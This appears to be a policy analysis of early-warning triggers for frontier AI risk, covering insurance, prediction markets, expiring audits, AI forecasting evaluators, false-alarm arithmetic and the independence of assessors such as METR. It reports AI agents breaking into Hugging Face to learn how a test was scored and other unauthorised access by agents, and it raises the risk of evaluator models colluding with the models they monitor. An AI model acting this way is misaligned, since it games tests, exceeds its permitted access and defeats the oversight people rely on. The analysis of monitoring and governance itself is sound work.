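An insurer that covers AI accidents has to estimate how often they happen and what they cost. Many insurers have preferred not to cover them because there is little history on which to base those estimates. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 US states by mid-2026.

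Exclusions mostly show that insurers don't know how to price the risk. The filings could look like an early warning because they came at about the time of the Hugging Face attack or before it, but the count covers policies for ordinary businesses and doesn't distinguish a careful developer from a reckless one. Insurers also have to file in each state, so one company's decision can be counted dozens of times.

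Cyber insurance went through a similar phase, as The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* explains. Ordinary policies at first covered hacking without mentioning it, then insurers excluded it and later sold separate policies for it. AI policies exist, but Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain. That exclusion could rule out most large models.

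A policy for a named model could be a good signal in principle. The insurer would have its own money at stake and could insist on seeing test results before it set a premium. However, the premium would reflect damage only up to the policy's limit:

insurer's expected cost = probability of an accident × the smaller of the damage and the limit.

An insurer whose policy has a $500 million limit pays the same for an accident that does $1 billion of damage as for one that does $1 trillion. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

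Outsiders also rarely see insurance terms, because the contracts are private. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed some details. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports rising costs for directors' liability insurance, uncapped promises to compensate others, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover. Directors' insurance can become more expensive simply because a company is about to list, so the rise is weak evidence about the models.

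There is no documented case in which insurance terms revealed a problem at a frontier developer before an assessor did. Insurers could plausibly warn earlier than assessors only if they examined individual developers and published what they charge.

### When a prediction market knows something

In a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents therefore implies a probability of about 30%. Someone with good reason to believe the chance is 50% expects to gain 20 cents per contract, and their buying pushes the price towards 50 cents.

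This works only if traders can expect enough profit to justify the research. In a thin market, where few people trade, a well-informed buyer moves the price after spending a few hundred dollars, so they can't earn enough to pay for a week of research. Distant events are harder still, because traders could earn interest on their money elsewhere. If the interest rate is 4%, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in five years is worth only 82 cents today, and a careless reader would mistake that price for a probability of 82%.

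In 2026, Asterisk (2026) published an analysis of the markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, two platforms on which people bet billions of dollars a month. About 90% of the betting on Kalshi concerns sports. The author, who built Google's current internal prediction market, picked out 6,797 markets that could be useful to decision-makers. More trading went with better accuracy only among markets that lasted 90 days or longer, about a quarter of the sample. The author's present company develops AI forecasters, which compete with such markets, and may therefore gain from a sceptical verdict. (Some people hope that AI forecasts could one day trigger action by regulators.)

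The analysis found that prediction markets are useful for monitoring known risks but not for detecting new ones, because too few people bet on a story until it is already big. In December 2021, Kalshi traders could bet on whether Covid cases in Germany would exceed 35,000 in the week ending 28 December. A week before the Omicron variant hit, the price implied a 3% chance, but cases passed the threshold. The forecast's Brier score, which is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, was (0.03 − 1)² = 0.94, where 1 is the worst possible.

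One such miss proves little, since events with a 3% chance sometimes happen. But Kalshi's Covid markets had several big misses, and their average trading volume was only $8,000. Yet in February 2020 the same author heard about Covid from Metaculus, a forecasting website without betting, early enough to cancel a trip.

Prediction markets on AI are small and mostly cover questions that are of little use for early warning. Asterisk counts dozens of markets, with $25 million in trading, on which company will have the best model on a given date. Many rely on a ranking based on user votes. Even a heavily reported event can surprise traders. In early September, Polymarket put the chance that Anthropic would list by 31 October at 88.5%, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), but the company listed 19 days after that deadline.

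A prediction market also needs somebody to write the question in advance. Before July, nobody would have thought to offer a contract on whether OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored. An assessor who reads the logs can find such behaviour without having imagined it first.

### Traders who already knew

In May 2023, a market on Manifold, a play-money platform, anticipated an important event in AI. On 20 May, a user asked whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Traders without inside knowledge quickly pushed the probability from 50% to 10%. Then people who had seen or heard of an unpublished statement began to buy.

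The Center for AI Safety published the statement on 30 May. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. Outsiders watching the trading had worked out days earlier that something was coming. But the market hovered around 50% for much of the time, partly because some insiders had agreed not to push it above 55% so they could keep buying cheaply. They also filled the comments with jokes to hide what they were doing.

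Outsiders could learn of the press release from the market about a week before it came out. The market revealed nothing new about the danger of AI, and the Center for AI Safety had asked for it to be taken down because a leak could have spoiled the launch.

Insider trading by a developer's employees could reveal more important facts, such as a failed safety test, but employees who trade on them risk dismissal. OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets, according to Asterisk. An assessor's staff could also leak information by trading on a draft report. The price would then move before the report was published, and the market would seem to have given an earlier warning than the assessor, even though the information came from the assessor's draft.

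### Paying for better markets

*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes that AI companies, other technology firms and philanthropists subsidise markets on AI. A sponsor would put money into a contract, and the platform would use that money to reward traders who make the market easier to trade in. Traders would still risk their own money on the price. The proposal focuses on employment and wages but also suggests contracts on results on tests such as ARC-AGI-3. It says that nobody knows how large the subsidies would have to be.

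It also sets four conditions for a good contract. People must be able to check the outcome, the data must keep appearing in the same form, no trader should be able to manipulate the result, and enough people must care. Contracts on published benchmarks could meet these conditions fairly well, at least until models solve the whole test. Months before an assessor gets the model, their prices might show that outsiders expect a jump in capability. Such a lead is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated one.

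Contracts on safety do worse. For example, a contract might pay out if OpenAI reports another break-in by its agents within three months. The outcome would depend on what one company chooses to disclose, which the proposal lists as a reason to reject a contract. OpenAI's staff would know the answer before anyone else, and the company could change it by delaying the announcement until the fourth month. Paying more traders to take part would not solve this, because the missing information is inside the company. The claim that prediction markets warn earlier than assessors about hidden dangers is unsupported.

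## How could an early signal set off a formal review?

Early signals about AI developers are too unreliable to prove that something is wrong, but they could be used to determine when a formal review starts. This requires a trigger, which is a rule fixed in advance that sets off an action when a signal passes a threshold. Without one, someone has to decide under pressure, as OpenAI's staff did when they let a hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June. A few laws contain triggers, such as duties to report serious incidents, but the more ambitious designs have not been put into practice.

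### Audit findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues build the trigger into the audit itself. It would work in four steps:

1. The auditor writes down the conditions on which a finding rests, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way users reach the model. The auditor also defines which changes are large enough to matter.
2. The company keeps a current record of these conditions and tells the auditor about changes it is planning. Automated monitoring raises an alert if the system departs from what the auditor certified.
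3. When a condition fails, the finding lapses or drops to a lower status at once. Nobody has to show that the change is dangerous.
4. The auditor reviews the change and decides whether the finding can stand again.

The reviews after major training runs, releases and serious incidents would happen even if every listed condition still held. Auditors would check whether the company's controls had been in place and whether its decisions about risk had been appropriate.

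Other industries have similar rules. A company with an information security certificate must keep its controls working continuously, and an aviation company must apply to amend its approval if it changes in ways that no longer meet the requirements. But AI developers change their products far more often, and a model's behaviour can drift without any single change an auditor could identify. Financial auditors have accepted ways to decide which errors are large enough to matter, but nobody has agreed on how large a gain in capability should cancel an AI audit. If every small update cancelled one, no developer would hold a valid finding for long, and Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting.

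If an auditor had certified in spring 2026 that agents in OpenAI's training and test environments could not reach the internet, under this design that finding would have lapsed on 26 May, when agents did reach it. That was 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face. But the auditor would have had to list internet access as a condition, and the OpenAI team that noticed the access would have had to report it to the auditor. An audit that covered only released models would have had no reason to include that condition.

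### Forecasts from inside the company

Validity conditions respond to changes that have already happened. Abaluck (2026) wants regulators to act before a model has shown a dangerous capability, as proposed in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. A government agency, or an outside body working for one, would use frontier models to build several forecasting systems, called "evaluators". These would have read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would independently estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if current plans went ahead.

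Every forecast has to be as precise as a betting contract, so that people can later agree on whether the event happened. Abaluck requires five components and illustrates them with a future OpenAI model:

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives the public general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | A biological incident involving AI kills at least 1 million people |
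| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Scope | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| The model's role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

If OpenAI added the safeguards, this forecast would no longer apply and the evaluators would need a new one. A company facing a pause would therefore have a good reason to change its plans, but also a reason to argue about which safeguards count as "enhanced". The model's role could be the hardest part to settle, because investigators might need years to work out how much a chatbot had helped an attacker.

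Under a rule for pausing and resuming work, the developer pauses further frontier development if the forecast probability of disaster passes a threshold, and human auditors carry out an extensive review. Work resumes only when the forecast probability of disaster, assuming that work resumes, has fallen for a fixed period. Without this condition, both sides could lobby over when the pause should end.

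Abaluck leaves the threshold for later analysis. A risk of more than 10% that humanity goes extinct within a year would call for immediate action, but much lower risks might too. How regulators combine several risks also matters. Abaluck mentions taking the highest one. If three unrelated disasters each had a probability of 4%, this method would give 4%, although the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%.

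The evidence that AI can forecast well comes from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that scores predictions about real events. In July 2024, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) beat the language models. Abaluck finds that the best models of 2025–26 are about as accurate as the median public participant, but still worse than superforecasters. Nobody collected human forecasts for the recent questions, so the comparison depends on two models whose periods overlapped, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4.1's Brier score was consistently about 0.015 better. The improvement since 2024 is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.013), and Abaluck chose the best recent model by its earlier results to avoid inflating the figure with a lucky winner.

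However, these scores are a poor measure of how well an evaluator forecasts disasters. If an event has a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who always says 1% gets an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and one who always says 5% gets 0.0115. The difference of 0.0016 is about a tenth of the gap between GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An evaluator could therefore overstate the risk of a disaster fivefold without getting a much worse score.

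Abaluck proposes checking the evaluators on events that happen more often. Nobody has yet shown that evaluators with inside information can beat public forecasts of release dates or of unreleased models' test scores. There is also no evidence that they can predict the precursors of a disaster, such as how much faster a new model could train older ones, how well it solves problems in biology labs, or how often it persuades people to do something costly. They would also have to outperform superforecasters and prediction markets on the same questions. Until they match superforecasters, Abaluck would supplement their forecasts with less frequent ones from superforecasters.

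An evaluator built on Anthropic's Claude must not carry OpenAI's code back to Anthropic, so Abaluck would run the evaluators in sealed environments that release only the probabilities, plus confidential explanations for the regulator. But if the regulator stopped a company's work because of a probability and kept the reasons confidential, the company would probably sue. The evaluators might also collude with the models they are watching. Using several kinds of evaluator, without telling developers which ones, makes collusion harder but not impossible.

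### From a question to a halt

A pause on all frontier development is a drastic response to a forecast that nobody has validated. A graded response would begin with something cheap and go further only as the evidence grew stronger. It might look like this:

| Step | What happens | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The regulator asks the developer something specific, and the developer must answer in writing within days | One signal |
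| Targeted review | Assessors examine the system or claim concerned, with access to logs and staff | A poor answer, or a second signal from a separate source |
| Restrictions | The developer limits what the model can reach while the review continues | A review that has confirmed part of the problem |
| Halt | The developer stops training or using the model | A confirmed serious problem, or a refusal to let assessors look |

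*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes something close to this for models that developers use internally, with a plan borrowed from banking regulation. Company staff, contracted testers, independent researchers and government evaluators would report worrying findings to a public coordinator. The coordinator would sort the reports by how much damage the model could do, whether anyone had confirmed the problem, and whether it had appeared at several developers. Each report would then go to the group of experts for its subject: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage of models. These groups would have plans ready, such as cutting a model off from the network, and could take extreme cases to the US National Security Council.

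Mehta would also scale the everyday safeguards to the risk. The calculation includes the hours experts have spent trying to break a model, with more weight for independent testers and for deeper access. In Mehta's provisional weights, an hour through the public interface counts as 0.2 and an hour with full access to the weights as 1, so if the testers are equally independent, 30 hours with full access count for more than 100 hours through the public interface. A model with a low total would need stricter controls, because nobody knows much about its weaknesses.

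Averages over the past weeks or quarters would set the normal level of control, so that a developer could not escape it with one good result. But if a model crossed a danger threshold in a test, the controls would tighten at once. For the industry as a whole, Mehta proposes an index of how fast capabilities are rising. If the index were high, the coordinator would have to explain publicly what it had decided and why, but would still be free to make its own decision. Bank regulators treat rapid growth in lending the same way, so they can overrule a false alarm as long as they explain why publicly.

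Parts of Mehta's system already exist. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its "early warning alert threshold" for hacking, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*. Apollo Research has proposed ranking the abilities that lead up to a dangerous one by how close each brings a model to unacceptable risk, which would provide several warning levels instead of one. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that developers' tiered safety policies fit well with the early phases of China's emergency planning. But the whole system is untested, and the US agencies that would run it have no power to demand reports.

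### How often would the alarm be false?

The reason to start with a question is that most alarms could be false, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a developer has a serious problem in 2% of months, and a signal fires in 60% of those months and 5% of the others. Over 1,000 months, the signal would fire in 12 of the 20 months with a problem and 49 of the 980 without one. So 12 of the 61 alarms would be right, or about 20%.

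Now add a second signal that is just as good and independent of the first. In months with a problem, both fire 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, which makes 7.2 months. In the other months both fire only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or 2.45 months. When both fire, the chance of a real problem is therefore 7.2 / 9.65, or about 75%. The price of this confidence is that the rule misses most of the problems:

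| Rule | Problem months caught | Alarms per 1,000 months | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 60% | 61 | 20% |
| Either of two independent signals | 84% | 112 | 15% |
| Both of two independent signals | 36% | 10 | 75% |
| Both signals, but the second often repeats the first | 48% | 34 | 28% |

A graded response can use more than one of these rules. Either signal could prompt a question to the developer, since asking takes little effort even if the alarm proves false. With six developers, a single signal would produce four or five alarms a year, and usually no more than one of them would be right. A regulator could send that many letters but could hardly stop that many training runs, so a stronger measure would need both signals.

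Whether a measure is worth taking depends on its cost. In the simplest case, it pays off if

probability of a problem × harm × share of the harm prevented > cost of the measure.

Suppose a serious problem would do $1 billion of damage. A review that costs $5 million and prevents half of that damage is worthwhile if the probability of the problem is above 1%. A halt that costs $400 million and prevents 80% is worthwhile only if the probability is above 50%. If one alarm puts the probability at 20%, it justifies a review but not a halt. A second, independent alarm would raise the probability enough to justify both.

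This result depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the damage were $1 trillion, a halt would be worth its cost above a probability of 0.05%. The chance of an undetected problem is almost 1% even in a month without an alarm, so a halt would be justified whether or not the alarm went off. A trigger would then not help decide when to halt, and the debate would have to be about whether to develop the model at all. People who agree about the probabilities may therefore still disagree about how to respond to an alarm, because they differ on how bad the worst case is.

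The 75% figure also depends on the signals being independent, which real signals seldom are. One leak can produce a newspaper story, a fall in the share price and a higher forecast within a day, and a regulator who counted three signals would be counting the leak three times. Abaluck's evaluators would use prediction-market prices as an input, so an evaluator and a market that agree should not count as two independent signals. AI forecasters of similar design make similar mistakes, and averaging their forecasts does not remove the errors they share. *Save 2050* (2026), a plan for a worldwide forecasting system, suggests rewarding forecasters whose errors differ from everyone else's.

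In the last row of the table, once the first signal has fired, the second also fires in 80% of the months with a problem and in half of the false alarms. Two alarms then mean only a 28% chance of a problem, hardly more than one alarm alone. Before moving up a step, a regulator should therefore find out where each signal came from. An engineer's report and an unusual pattern in a victim's logs are stronger evidence together than ten articles based on the same anonymous source.

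To find similar alarms at different companies, Mehta's coordinator would look for a method of breaking safeguards that works on two developers' models within the same period. The cause may be something the developers share, such as a cloud provider, a software tool or a source of training data. If so, the two alarms are not independent, but they do show where to look for the cause.

### Gaming, manipulation and arbitrary thresholds

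A company that knows which signal starts a review has a reason to avoid setting it off. It can train its models to do well on whatever the regulator measures, without making them safer. Banks similarly chose favourable assumptions in their own risk models, and regulators responded by requiring a bank's own figure to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta proposes that developers publish both their own risk figure and a standard one, which would make a large gap visible. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes requiring a system to pass on several dimensions at once, so that high accuracy could not make up for weak oversight, and requiring logs or other evidence for every score.

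Stopping a company from hiding things is harder. Abaluck proposes heavy fines, the loss of permission to train or deploy frontier models, and criminal charges for wilful concealment. Brundage and colleagues propose a simpler remedy: if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Neither works against a company that avoids looking for problems, because it has nothing to conceal. OpenAI knew about the internet access in May only because a team had noticed it and left a record. If a report like that led straight to a halt, other teams would learn to look less closely. The first step should therefore be mild when a company reports a problem itself.

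Outsiders might also set off the trigger on purpose. In a thin prediction market, a few hundred dollars can move the price, so a rival could use a small trade to trigger a review of a competitor. A trader could bet against a developer's shares and then push up the price of a contract that pays out if an accident happens. Regulators can limit the damage by using the average price over a week or more and responding to it with no more than a question. *Save 2050* adds audits for manipulation and a right of appeal to a human.

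Market prices can be misleading even when traders bet honestly. If traders expect a review to prevent the accident, they will bet less on the accident, and the price may stay too low to trigger the review. Abaluck's forecasts partly avoid this problem because they are about what would happen if the work continued as planned.

Governments may also abuse a trigger. Mehta warns that a coordinator could use safety reports to punish a developer that had fallen out of political favour. The proposed protections include legal limits on how the reports may be used, court review, and a date on which the system expires unless the legislature renews it.

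Critics can also object that any threshold is arbitrary. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers' thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them or to check whether a model has crossed one. The paper derives common thresholds for hacking and biology from the expected harm, and one for automated AI research from the observed rate of progress. This at least lets people argue about the inputs. But a threshold based on expected harm is only as reliable as the harm estimate, and the example above shows how much that estimate can change the threshold.

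Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to the public, and have used talk of an arms race to justify lower standards. This is a strong reason not to let developers choose the level at which regulators may halt them, but it counts less against a threshold for asking a question, because setting that threshold badly does little harm.

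Measures also go out of date. Early rules identified frontier models by the computing power used in pre-training, the first and once the largest stage of training. Brundage and colleagues note that later stages and the computing power used to produce answers then became more important, so the old measure left out more of what mattered. They want thresholds that regulators can revise, and technically skilled regulators who can quickly exempt companies covered by mistake.

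### Why rivals may not believe a warning

All three designs assume that somebody will take the warning seriously. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines why competing developers might not. It assumes two laboratories, each with an early warning system whose evidence the other cannot see. Each laboratory decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to its rival.

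In this setting, a laboratory gains if its rival slows down, so the rival has reason to suspect that even an honest warning exaggerates the danger. The model gives two results. The first is a "hysteresis trap" (hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay as it is after conditions have changed). Because laboratories fear losing their place in the race, they demand so much evidence of risk before acting that even a compelling warning does not lead to joint safety work. The second is that a laboratory can undermine trust in everything it shares if it shares only its most alarming evidence to make a warning sound more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

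An example with invented numbers, which are not part of that model, shows why verification has to be so good. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious danger. It is sure there would be a warning if the danger were real, and it expects a 50% chance of a false warning if it were not. A warning then raises its estimate only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 18%. If the rival could expose half of all false warnings, a warning it had not exposed would raise the estimate to 31%. If it could expose nine in ten, the estimate would rise to 69%. A rival that acts only above 50% would have to be able to expose almost four in five false warnings before a warning could lead it to act.

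Developers already face this kind of suspicion outside the laboratory. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a New York politician on technology companies' "long history" of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A company that asks for rules may benefit from them even if it is right about the danger.

Other models of the race suggest that even a warning everyone believes may not be enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories, which get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, or in 69 months if a common rule restrains their research. Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less. Each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025),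 a limited disaster would not change the race on its own, and under some conditions would speed it up, unless governments used the occasion to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

Faster monitoring can backfire. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a model in which firms decide when to stop a dangerous race. At intermediate levels of trust, finding out sooner whether a rival has stopped tempts each firm to wait for the other. The firms have reason to keep an agreement to stop only if they find out fast enough.

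These models are simplified and don't estimate what real companies would do, but they suggest two features for a trigger. First, an assessor with access to several developers could confirm a warning without asking any of them to trust a rival. Second, if the danger lies in a method they all use, the response should apply to all of them. Halting only one company would give the others the lead, so its managers would fight the halt.

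### Trying a trigger on past cases

The early steps of a graded response are the easiest part to test, because researchers could reconstruct many of the signals from public sources. They would need:

- a list of serious problems at each developer, with the dates on which each one arose and came to light;
- a dated record of the signals for every month, including the months in which nothing happened;
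- a rule that they had fixed before looking at the outcomes;
- evidence of what the developer knew at the time, to judge whether a question would have produced a useful answer.

Collections of incidents from open sources, such as *Scheming in the wild* (2026), could supply part of the list. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out seven indicators that could serve as signals, including gradual changes in a model's behaviour after release.

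Such a test might find that a trigger based on public signals could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the three early signs before it were all inside OpenAI. But Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that unknown agents had broken in. Under a standing rule, every frontier developer could have been asked that day whether the agents were its own. OpenAI discovered on 20 July, partly by chance, that they were. Asking developers about any unauthorised access by their agents since January might also have led to earlier disclosure of the incidents at Anthropic and Google and of the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, if the companies already knew of them or would have searched their logs.

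There are too few known incidents to estimate a signal's detection rate precisely. If a signal fired before four of six incidents, its detection rate would be 67%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 96%. The false alarm rate is easier to estimate because there are many months with no known incident, though some of those months had incidents that became known only later. Until August, June would have counted as a month without a breach of the Medicare portal, so an alarm in June would have looked false.

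To test Brundage and colleagues' design on past events, researchers would need a developer's internal logs as well as public records. They would also have to write the validity conditions without using what they now know about the attack on Hugging Face. Abaluck's forecasts are even harder to test this way. Researchers would need copies of code, training records and notes as they stood at the time, and forecasting models whose training data ended before the events. If a model had been trained on reports of the attack, researchers could not tell whether it would have predicted it.

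Mehta proposes exercises instead. One team would stage an incident, such as the theft of a model by an insider, and another would respond, so that observers could time the response and check whether anyone carried out the repairs. Exercises can test the steps after an alarm, but they can't show how often real alarms are false. Measuring that requires a record of signals made as they appear. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recommends that investigators start long-term records of the agents already in use and treat developers' own safety disclosures as critically as any other source.

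## Can assessors be independent, and are there enough of them?

An early signal can start a review only if a qualified assessor has time for it, and the review helps only if the assessor can bear the consequences of reporting bad news. Assessors depend on developers for money and for access, which the company can withdraw. They are also tied to developers through friendships and careers, and the company has control over what they publish. Each of these four forms of dependence can soften or delay a finding.

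### How dependence changes a finding

An assessor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to word its findings mildly, because it wants the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in an interview with CNBC (2026) what happens to an auditor after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Such an assessor may also demand more evidence for criticism than for praise, and collecting the extra evidence takes time.

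Access can have the same effect without any payment. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and free use of companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Anthropic provides laptops and offices for the METR researchers working there, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power, which he blames for the rushed tests before releases. An evaluator who turns down an offer of four days' access may not get to test the model at all.

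Personal ties are harder for readers to see. METR works out of Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and it has disclosed that some people who worked on one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. An assessor may believe a friend's explanation too readily, though a friend may also answer questions much faster than a stranger would.

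Assessors' former and future employers can also affect their independence. METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. She has written that she sold all her OpenAI shares to limit conflicts of interest. When she left, she signed a release with a non-disparagement clause, which she now thinks is unlikely to be enforceable. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim (2026) compares outside experts' moves to AI companies with the revolving door between regulators and industry. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in fields such as philosophy and economics.

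Companies' control over publication mainly causes delay. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR gave each of the four participating companies a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could use. A joint report like this may have to wait for the slowest company.

The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, requires them to disclose many of these conflicts. That requirement is how the public learned that SecureBio had only four business days with Astra. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in the standard. Evaluators must disclose whether a competitor of the developer owns them, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a developer offers an evaluator four times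 his salary while he is still evaluating it. A simple rule against job talks during an evaluation would close that gap, but no disclosure rule can stop an evaluator from worrying about future access.

### Where METR's money comes from

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC reported that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. In October 2024, for example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single initiative, more than METR's total contributions for that year.

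METR's listed donors include foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. It also gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. METR used to be less strict. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an undated forum post, its founder wrote that it was open to such donations, except from senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding.

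Indirect ties remain possible. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the blogger Kevin Bass that METR ultimately relies on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares, and the head of Coefficient Giving, one of the two funders Bass names, says the organisation did not receive them. Neither funder appears on METR's public list, but the list ends with "many others".

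Forbes put the holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, or about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. If a harsh review lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, the holding would lose up to $77 million, more than METR raised in those six months. Such a donor would have a financial reason to prefer a mild review, but this doesn't show that any donor has tried to influence METR. METR could address much of the suspicion by publishing how much each large donor gives and whether the donor holds shares in a developer. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 does not require donors' stakes to be public.

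### Is METR a real check on Anthropic?

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside AI companies. Four days later, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered no, for three reasons: METR is not meaningfully independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

Gyges relies on METR's own disclosures about Constellation and its social ties. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if its staff had to meet the same rules as accountants.

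METR's openness about its ties is a partial answer, because readers who know of a tie can discount the findings, though they can't know by how much. METR has also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which, it told NPR, it weighs "required skills and potential bias". *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes Apollo Research's own policy.

METR's record is a better reply. In May it said that Anthropic's argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November it said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company claimed not to have reached. An assessor that cared only about keeping its access would be very unlikely to have published either. However, outsiders can see only the criticism that METR published, so they can't tell whether it toned anything down.

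The accountants' rule would also be hard to apply in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of computer systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies during their careers. An accounting firm has enough auditors to replace one who has a conflict, but METR often can't do the same. It could still keep the friends and former colleagues of a company's staff off the team that assesses that company, which would answer much of Gyges's objection without excluding METR.

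Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic has compared METR's team with the inspectors that regulators place in banks, but the company can end METR's access. Doing so after a critical report would look terrible, which gives METR some protection, but that protection depends on public attention.

Some of this criticism applies more to Amodei's description of METR's role than to METR's own. In an older statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability". Its work has become much deeper since then, and it can now tell the public things that Anthropic would rather not say. That is useful even though METR can't make Anthropic do anything.

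### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three researchers, whom the press identified as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes the company as saying they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Some of the conduct involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

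Korbak has said he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that The Wall Street Journal, which first named the three researchers, did not connect their dismissals to that work. The reports did not identify the information allegedly leaked or the organisation that received it.

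Korbak and Balesni believe that OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. Their account and the company's may describe the same conduct, since an employee who gives an evaluator a document without approval both helps the evaluator and breaks a rule on confidential information. The dispute would then be about whether the rule was reasonable and how serious the breach was.

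The three published an open letter to OpenAI's board and several of its safety bodies. OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. It could let an independent lawyer read the investigation file and say whether contact with assessors was the reason for the firings.

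The dismissals may have affected assessments, whatever the reason for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is one side's account, but such fear would be hard for an assessor to notice, because frightened staff simply mention fewer problems. When OpenAI announced its embedded assessors 46 days later, Apollo and Transluce received lists of approved staff. The lists limit whom the assessors can talk to, but the employees on them at least know that they are allowed to talk. OpenAI could reduce the fear further by promising not to punish anyone for answering an assessor's questions honestly.

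### Few people, many companies

METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, CNBC reports, while the leading developers employ thousands. In late November, METR's website listed 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership. The embedded team at Anthropic has six members. Teams of that size at six developers would need 36 researchers, more than the technical staff METR listed.

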